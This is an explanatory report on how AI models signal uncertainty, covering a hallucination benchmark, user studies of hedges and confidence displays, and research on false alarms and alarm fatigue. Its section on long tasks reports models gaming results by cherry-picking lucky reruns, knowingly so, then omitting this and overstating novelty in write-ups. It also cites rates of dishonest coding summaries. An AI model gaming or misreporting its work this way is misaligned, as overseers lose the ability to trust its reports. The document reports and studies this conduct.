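Newer models have long since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. The broadest comparison of current models is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model earns a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

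In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a net score of 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

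Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. These figures and the net scores together give a rough breakdown of each model's responses to 100 questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
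| Declined or only partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Share right among right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |

*(Rounded, so the first column adds up to 101.)*

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at declining to answer when it doesn't have the answer. Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Which model serves a user better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Fable 5.1 is better if wrong answers carry no penalty. The two are equal when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better when the penalty is larger. For someone who will act on a legal or medical answer without checking it, the appropriate penalty is probably far larger.

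A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In an earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate at 1%, which a model can achieve by declining nearly every question.

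Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something false despite having the correct information, when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

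The benchmark's scores depend on whether a model answers, not on how confident it says it is, so they are evidence only about abstention. A model that scores well could still attach badly calibrated percentages to its answers.

### Reports on long tasks

When a model works on its own for hours or days, the user may see little besides the final write-up, so the model has to signal the limits of its competence there. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how far such write-ups can be trusted. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training language models. It then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

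Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reported better results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the ones that scored well by chance. The best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean, which can easily be mistaken for progress.

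Their transcripts show that both models recognised that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's write-up did not mention the repetition. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or incoherent.

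This was one research task and a handful of models, so it can't show how common such reports are. Other evidence is more favourable. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's documentation, gives Fable 5 a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A model may well report honestly on ordinary coding but less honestly after days of failed experiments, when it has little success to report.

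A system can also misjudge its work without concealing anything. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments, caught some of its own fabrications and did not cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and reviewed its own papers too leniently. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 and 1 out of 6.

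### Errors without any sign of doubt

All the methods of measuring confidence fail when a model has learned something false as firmly as it has learned true things. Its token probabilities and stated confidence are high, and repeated samples agree. Kumaran and colleagues looked in Gemma's activations, just before it answered, for a sign of whether the answer would be right. The signal they found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the 0.62 they got from token probabilities. They searched at one point in one model, so a better probe might find more. But on this evidence, Gemma declined to answer when its confidence was low, whether or not it was wrong.

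Some of Fable 5.1's 22 wrong answers per 100 were probably guesses that it could have marked as guesses. Better reporting would help with those, but the benchmark's scores don't show how many there were.

Models can also misjudge their accuracy on whole kinds of task, and good average calibration can hide this. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 routine tax questions with 95% accuracy and 10 questions about foreign trusts with 35% accuracy, and states 89% confidence every time. It gets 89 of the 100 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on average, but a person asking about a foreign trust sees "89%" on answers that are usually wrong. Similarly, GPT-4o's hedges were informative on science questions but slightly misleading on school mathematics.

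People can measure this kind of limit by testing the model on each kind of question separately. A developer could then attach the measured accuracy to every answer about, for example, foreign trusts, and the model would only need to recognise the topic, not detect its own mistakes. Artificial Analysis already breaks its scores down by field and, for software engineering, by programming language. Categories that broad can still miss a narrow gap, because a model may know a country's tax law well but get the rules for one type of trust wrong.

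## Which expressions of doubt make users rely less on wrong answers?

A developer whose model produces a usable confidence estimate still has to decide how to show it. The developer can have the model open its answer with "I'm not sure", give a percentage or mark the doubtful words in colour, or can print the same disclaimer under every answer. Researchers compare these options by giving people answers from an AI that is often wrong and counting how many of the wrong answers they accept.

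### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. Everyone could also search the internet.

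One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group got no help from the AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right, and the experiment measures the effect of the wording alone.

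| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported doing their own search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

*The first group never saw the AI's answers, so 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer independently.*

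First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. With impersonal hedges, agreement also fell and accuracy rose, but neither change was significant. People with no AI had the highest accuracy and also finished faster.

That last result depends on an AI that is wrong half the time, but it also shows that people check less when they are given an answer. People without the AI ran searches for nearly every question, while people who saw its unhedged answers did so for fewer than one in five. The AI's answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when they were right and cut it from 64.7% to 33.0% when they were wrong.

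An AI's answer can also make users doubt themselves less. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues in which the share of participants willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when they had AI advice. Participants' accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, which implies that most of the advice was wrong, yet their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

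Each person in the two hedged groups saw some answers with a hedge and some without, so Kim and colleagues could also look at how a hedge affected people's responses to the answer it was attached to.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
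| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Here the impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI's answer was wrong, compared with 8 for the first-person hedge. But it also led more people to reject right answers, lowering their accuracy on those by 12 points, compared with 3 for the first-person hedge.

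The first-person group did better overall mainly because its members were more careful even when the AI didn't hedge. They got 73.6% of questions right when the AI's answer was unhedged and 75.7% when it was hedged, both well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. So the first-person hedges seem to have worked mostly as a general warning about the system.

The participants' explanations fit this reading. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People have more reason to doubt the AI's next answer if they think the AI is limited than if they think the last question was hard.

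The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, with only four questions of each kind per person, so the difference between the two wordings needs a direct test. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* already presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

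### Plain answers sound confident

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, and readers have to interpret that too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. The reply broke off before the answer, so they could judge only the wording.

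People relied on answers with confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a doubtful one. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as confident ones. A model that never hedges will therefore seem sure of everything. Such models may be common, since *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) notes that the answers its researchers generated contained no words such as "might" or "possibly" unless they asked for them.

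In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost between the model and the reader. They had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from three models were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants.

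| | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. They also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Readers who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than those who didn't.

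In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers had less confidence in answers whose explanations began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most confidence in those that began "I am sure". Across the models, readers also had more confidence when the explanations were long (for GPT-3.5, a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for short ones). Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (an average AUROC of 0.54) than when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was (0.57). So if a developer adds a hedge to a long, fluent explanation, the explanation may undo part of the hedge's effect.

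People may also be biased toward seeing an AI as more confident than a person. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, 506 people across seven experiments watched either a person or an artificial agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and then rated how confident that person or agent seemed. Participants rated the artificial agent as more confident, even though the same process generated the choices and response times for both.

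The bias also appeared in a general knowledge quiz and was weaker when the task was to categorise emotions. When Colombatto and Fleming changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities, the bias changed too, which suggests that people infer confidence partly from how able they expect an agent to be. Participants saw choices and timings, not written answers, so it is unclear whether they would also read more confidence into an AI's sentence than into the same sentence from a person. If they do, a chatbot may need to hedge more strongly than a colleague would to convey the same doubt.

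### When doubt falls on the wrong answers

Kim's hedges were random, so they show the effect of the wording alone. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite extreme, a signal that always marks the right cases. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

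The researchers called the AI's confidence "calibrated" when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" when it was the other way round.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8 | 7 |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |

*For the other five puzzles, the AI was moderately confident.*

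Low-confidence labels were especially harmful when the advice was right. People whose first answer was wrong usually still gave a wrong answer after seeing right advice with such a label. Wrong advice led more people to abandon right answers when the AI expressed high confidence than when it expressed low confidence.

The 20-point gain is an upper bound on what a confidence label could do in this task, because "calibrated" means much more here than usual. In these eight cases, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, which is perfect discrimination (an AUROC of 1). The models in Steyvers's experiments reached 0.75 to 0.78, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 on the factual questions described earlier. No real model could reproduce the calibrated condition, though none would be as misleading as the miscalibrated one.

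Participants met both kinds of case in the same session. If right and wrong answers were spread about evenly within each kind, the labels distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance over the whole session (AUROC of about 0.53). People still followed the confident advice and discounted the hesitant advice, as if the labels were reliable. One reason may be that Fregosi and colleagues kept wrong or miscalibrated advice out of the first three puzzles so that participants wouldn't lose trust early. They also used different puzzles for each kind of case, in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

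*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests something closer to the choice a developer faces. In the experiment, 210 people judged messages from a puzzle task that GPT-4.1 had worked on. About half the placements were wrong. For one group, the researchers used the true solution to add hedges to the mistakes. For another, they hedged about the same share of turns but chose those where the model's uncertainty was high.

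| | Generic messages | Hedges placed using the solution | Hedges placed using the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How correct people thought the moves were (0–100) | 77.6 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| How confident the messages seemed (0–100) | 85.5 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with generic messages | – | Yes | Not to a similar degree |

Both kinds of hedge made the messages seem less confident and the moves seem less likely to be right. Only the hedges placed using the solution clearly helped people tell good moves from bad ones, about as much as seeing the puzzle board did. The other hedges were based on the model's uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, so they often appeared on right moves. The condition with those hedges was exploratory and had only 42 people, but it illustrates how a hedge can lower trust without improving anyone's judgement.

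People can quickly learn to use a reliable hedge. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round version of their capitals game in which participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. Participants saw their result after each round. When confident phrases always came with right answers and doubtful phrases with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

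Two other groups of 25 saw five misleading phrases among the first 20 questions, then 30 rounds of reliable ones. The group that had seen doubtful phrases on right answers recovered fully, to 98%. The group that had seen confident phrases on wrong answers reached only 86%. This second group also became slightly more likely to rely on doubtful phrases, although every answer with such a phrase was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, so the percentages are probably too high. The difference suggests that early overconfidence does more lasting harm than early underconfidence.

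### Scores and highlights inside the answer

When a long answer is mostly right, a single hedge doesn't show the reader which part may be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed signals help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions of the kind Kim used, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants had degrees and experience with language models but didn't work in medicine. They could click the links in the answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

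One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it in one of three forms:

- **A score for the whole answer**, which the model stated as a percentage and the screen showed as a bar.
- **A score for each step**, in a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it.
- **Highlighted words**, with a darker red for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

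| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole-answer score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Step scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Highlighting words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues give slightly different figures for wrong answers elsewhere in the paper, but the order of the four groups is the same.

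Marking doubtful words in red made people agree more, possibly because they took the unmarked words to be reliable. Token probabilities also partly reflect the choice of wording, so the red may have fallen on words that had little to do with whether the answer was right. Participants were divided about the highlights, and some described them as an "attention guide" to what needed checking.

The step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. By the paper's estimates, link clicks fell from 56% to 32% and web searches from 34% to 25%. The paper's breakdowns of link clicks don't match these totals well, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. One participant in this group saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram looked like the result of an investigation, so people may have studied it instead of investigating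 for themselves.

People who saw step scores searched the web more often when the AI was wrong (an estimated 34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), while the group with no scores showed no significant difference. Step scores and whole-answer scores also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. But people with scores searched less overall, and their answers were no more accurate.

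### Warnings that apply to every answer

The simplest way to signal a system's limits is a line under the chat box saying that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. In one experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with the standard warning as without it. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that targeted the AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

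A more prominent disclaimer can change how much people rely on advice, but not always as intended. Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on law school admission problems and numerical estimates. They tried a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Any measure that makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce overreliance, so an experiment that counts only the wrong answers people accept can make a poor signal look good.

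Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI got wrong. In three tasks, this helped them catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Drivers who knew about a limit in advance often failed to act on it, but they had only seconds to respond, whereas someone reading an AI's answer has time to compare it with the description. The evidence is limited, and none of the studies in the review compared error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment.

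### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table below compares directions of change, not sizes.

| Signal | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | Fewer people follow it | Slightly fewer people follow it | More internet searches |
| Impersonal hedge, placed at random (Kim and colleagues) | Fewer people follow it | Fewer people follow it | More time spent; no significant rise in searches |
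| High or low confidence that always matches correctness (Fregosi and colleagues) | People resist it better | People adopt it more often | Not measured |
| Whole-answer score (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant drop |
| Step scores (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | Fewer link clicks and searches |
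| Highlighted words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | More people follow it | More people follow it | No significant drop |
| General disclaimer (Blanchard and colleagues) | Little or mixed effect | Little or mixed effect | Rarely measured |
| Description of where the AI fails (Blanchard and colleagues) | People catch more errors | Reliance becomes more appropriate | Better verification |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people could consult another source. Kim's participants could search the internet, and those who did so without the AI were right 74% of the time. The AI was right 50% of the time, so a hedge that led people to search instead led them to a better source, even though the hedges were random.

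Steyvers's participants had only their own knowledge to rely on when they doubted the AI. The researchers simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match. On those trials, participants' estimates of how likely the AI was to be right were better calibrated and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Their final answers were no more accurate, though, because they had nothing better to replace the AI's answers with. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI would have been right 39% of the time.

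Villavicencio's participants may have gained nothing from the uncertainty scores because they had less room to improve than Kim's. Even with no uncertainty shown, they rejected about half the AI's wrong answers, whereas Kim's participants rejected only a third. Many of Villavicencio's participants said they checked because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, and the search panel may have reminded them. Lack of a search engine doesn't explain the result, since they had one on the screen. The scores also came from a model that was often confident when wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in the study.

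The AI's accuracy matters just as much. Kim, Fregosi, Zhou and Villavicencio all used systems that were right about half the time, which makes almost any loss of trust look useful. In Kim's data, a first-person hedge improved results by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by 3.0 when it was right. If those effects held at other levels of accuracy, the hedge would help only on answers with less than a 74% chance of being right, because 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) ≈ 0.74. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold would be about 57%. A highly accurate system that hedged at random would therefore make its users worse off, but one that hedged only the answers least likely to be right could still help them.

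The effect of highlighted words on users' accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. Highlighted words raised agreement by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out when the AI is right half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same shift would raise users' accuracy by almost 5 points, though they would also accept more of its mistakes. An experiment on a weak model can therefore make a signal look better or worse than it would be on a strong one.

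All these experiments also took place in a single session, mostly with paid online participants answering questions that had no bearing on their lives. A person asking about their own symptoms has more reason to check the answers. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year has also had far longer to form habits than Kim's participants, who each saw four hedges and got no feedback on individual answers. Zhou's game comes closest to learning through repeated use, with feedback after each of its 50 rounds, but few chatbot users find out so promptly, or at all, which answers were wrong.

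## How often can a system warn before people stop heeding it?

Participants in Kim's experiment saw at most four hedges, all in one sitting. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see hundreds in a year, and will find that many of the hedged answers were fine. People who work with alarms have dealt with many false ones for decades, and researchers have measured when they stop responding. In those experiments, whether people respond depends heavily on the share of warnings that turn out to be true. That share falls as the monitored system becomes more reliable, unless the detector improves too.

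### Missed errors and false alarms

*Signal detection theory* describes how to decide from uncertain evidence whether to raise an alarm. When a model flags its own doubtful answers, each answer has one of four outcomes. Flagging a wrong answer is a *hit*, and leaving it unflagged is a *miss*. Flagging a right answer is a *false alarm*, and leaving it unflagged is a *correct rejection*.

The model gives each answer a doubt score and flags those above a threshold. Some right answers have higher doubt scores than some wrong ones, so a lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more right answers. To reduce both missed errors and false warnings, the developer needs a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

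Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and at a middle threshold it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.93, and other thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers missed | Right answers flagged | Flags that are true | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
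|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 3 | 285 | 14% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| High | 21 | 29 | 10 | 69% | 3.0% |

*(Counts are rounded. A flag is true if the flagged answer is wrong.)*

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ford accepted missed obstacles to avoid needless braking, whereas hospitals tolerate many false alarms because a missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient.

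### Fewer errors, fewer true warnings

The share of flags that are true also depends on how often the model is wrong:

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = (wrong answers / right answers) × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

At the middle threshold, the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are (50/950) × (0.8/0.1) = 0.42, a probability of about 30%. If the developer then releases a better model that gets only 1% of answers wrong, with the same detector, the odds fall to (10/990) × 8 = 0.08, a probability of about 7.5%. The detector now flags 107 answers in 1,000, and 8 of them are wrong.

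Users who ignore these flags may be behaving sensibly. If checking always catches an error when there is one, a flagged answer from the older model is worth checking when an error would be more than 3.4 times as bad as having to check. For the newer model, the error would have to be more than 13 times as bad. An error about a drug dose would easily be serious enough to justify checking, but an error about a film's release date probably would not.

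The developer could raise the threshold until 30% of flags were correct again, but the detector would then catch only 42% of the errors. To keep catching 80%, it would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of right answers to 1.9%, which means raising its AUROC from 0.93 to 0.98. A better model therefore needs a better detector to keep its warnings as believable as before. GPT-4o's corrected confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 on factual questions.

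### When people ignore alarms

Breznitz (1984) named the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or not at all after false alarms. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), just under 10% of participants ignored the alarms when 25% were true and answered every alarm when 75% were true. In other studies, people answered about the same share of alarms as were true. This *probability matching* is usually a poor strategy. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them makes the right choice 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

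Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants could not check an alarm, most either responded to nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were true. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when a second task kept them busier.

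Chatbot users can usually check an answer, so flags that are right less than half the time might still be useful to people who aren't in a hurry. When users can't check, flags that are right less than about half the time risk being ignored. For half its flags to be right, the model that errs on 1% of answers would have to leave about three quarters of its errors unflagged.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

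*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense, is carrying on as normal while the alarm is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alert, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alerts that were right 60% of the time, with either 32 false alarms and no misses or 32 misses and no false alarms. The researchers told these two groups which kind of mistake to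 expect.

The group with false alarms detected failures less well than the group with no alert, with discrimination scores (d′, where higher is better) of 2.04 and 3.03. The group with misses scored 2.61, which was not significantly different from the score with no alert. Although their alert was silent only when the gauge was fine, the students with false alarms controlled the target worse during silent periods than those with the perfect alert, apparently because they kept watching the gauge.

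The groups had only eight students each, and failures were far more common than on most real equipment. Results from other experiments differ on which mistake does more harm. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people's behaviour changed sharply with small differences in how reliably silence meant that nothing was wrong, but not with similar differences in how reliable the alarms were. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft and was right 75% of the time. The pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. Wickens and Colcombe also note that people's dependence on an aid may vary with how obvious its errors are, which could explain some of the differences between studies.

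### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people with and without an automated diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in how much it helped. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. They could have avoided this by ignoring the aid, as people sometimes do after too many false alarms, but Wickens and Colcombe observe that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better without its advice.

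Reliability in this estimate means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those in which it correctly gives no warning. The detector in the example classifies about 90% of answers correctly whether the model errs on 5% of answers or 1%. Its reliability is therefore far above 70% at both error rates, even though only 7.5% of its flags are correct at the 1% rate. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99% reliable at that rate.

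Wickens and Dixon also did not account for whether people could check the alarms, which made a large difference in Manzey's experiments. Their 70% estimate is good evidence that a poor aid can do harm, but it is not a suitable target for a chatbot's warnings.

### 187 alarms per bed per day

Hospital staff hear alarms at a rate that no laboratory experiment has sustained for long. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco medical centre for 31 days. The monitors issued 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

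Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in some leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked, so the overall figure is not typical of every patient. But 87% of the alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, were also false, and those came from 183 patients.

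Even true alarms often required no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, patients had 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment under the guidelines. All 12 were life-threatening, so a nurse who ignored these alarms would nearly always have been right but could have let a patient die.

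Some of the excess came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's usual heart rate was close to the default limit. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. They also want hospitals to be able to delay alarms so that brief changes don't set them off. In the cardiac unit, 80% of the alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart lasted less than 30 seconds.

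Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites other research that found false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% and reported that some nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. This loss of sensitivity is called *alarm fatigue*. In a widely reported 2010 case, a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's fatal cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

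### More than one level of warning

A system can also vary the strength of its warnings. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a *likelihood alarm display*, which shows how likely it is that something is wrong. People performed a tracking task while monitoring four displayed numbers for a signal. The likelihood display helped them divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily demand more attention.

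In the example with 50 errors, the model could give a strong warning above the high threshold and a mild one between the middle and high thresholds. About 30 answers would carry the strong warning, and 69% of them would be wrong. About 105 more would carry the mild warning, and 18% of those would be wrong. A user could check every answer with a strong warning and check the others only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

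People don't always make good use of the extra information in a graded warning. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report that three-stage alarms outperformed two-stage alarms with a low threshold in earlier research. But they note that people given four stages might treat the lower two alike and the upper two alike, which would turn the system back into a two-stage alarm. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an accurate aid gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty, but people combined its advice with their own judgement so inefficiently that they lost much of the potential benefit.

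### What repeated hedges do to chatbot users

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use and depend on an AI. After eight questions, people who had seen no hedges rated their willingness at 3.25 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen first-person hedges on half the answers averaged 2.91. One person in the second group complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal hedges did not lower the rating, which averaged 3.36. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people believed the system was.

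The drop is modest and reflects what people said they would do, not whether they stopped using a product. The hedges were also random, so they didn't show people which answers were doubtful. Accurate hedges might cause a smaller drop. Still, the first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, so a company that judges its chatbot by how much people use it could have a reason to remove hedges that help users.

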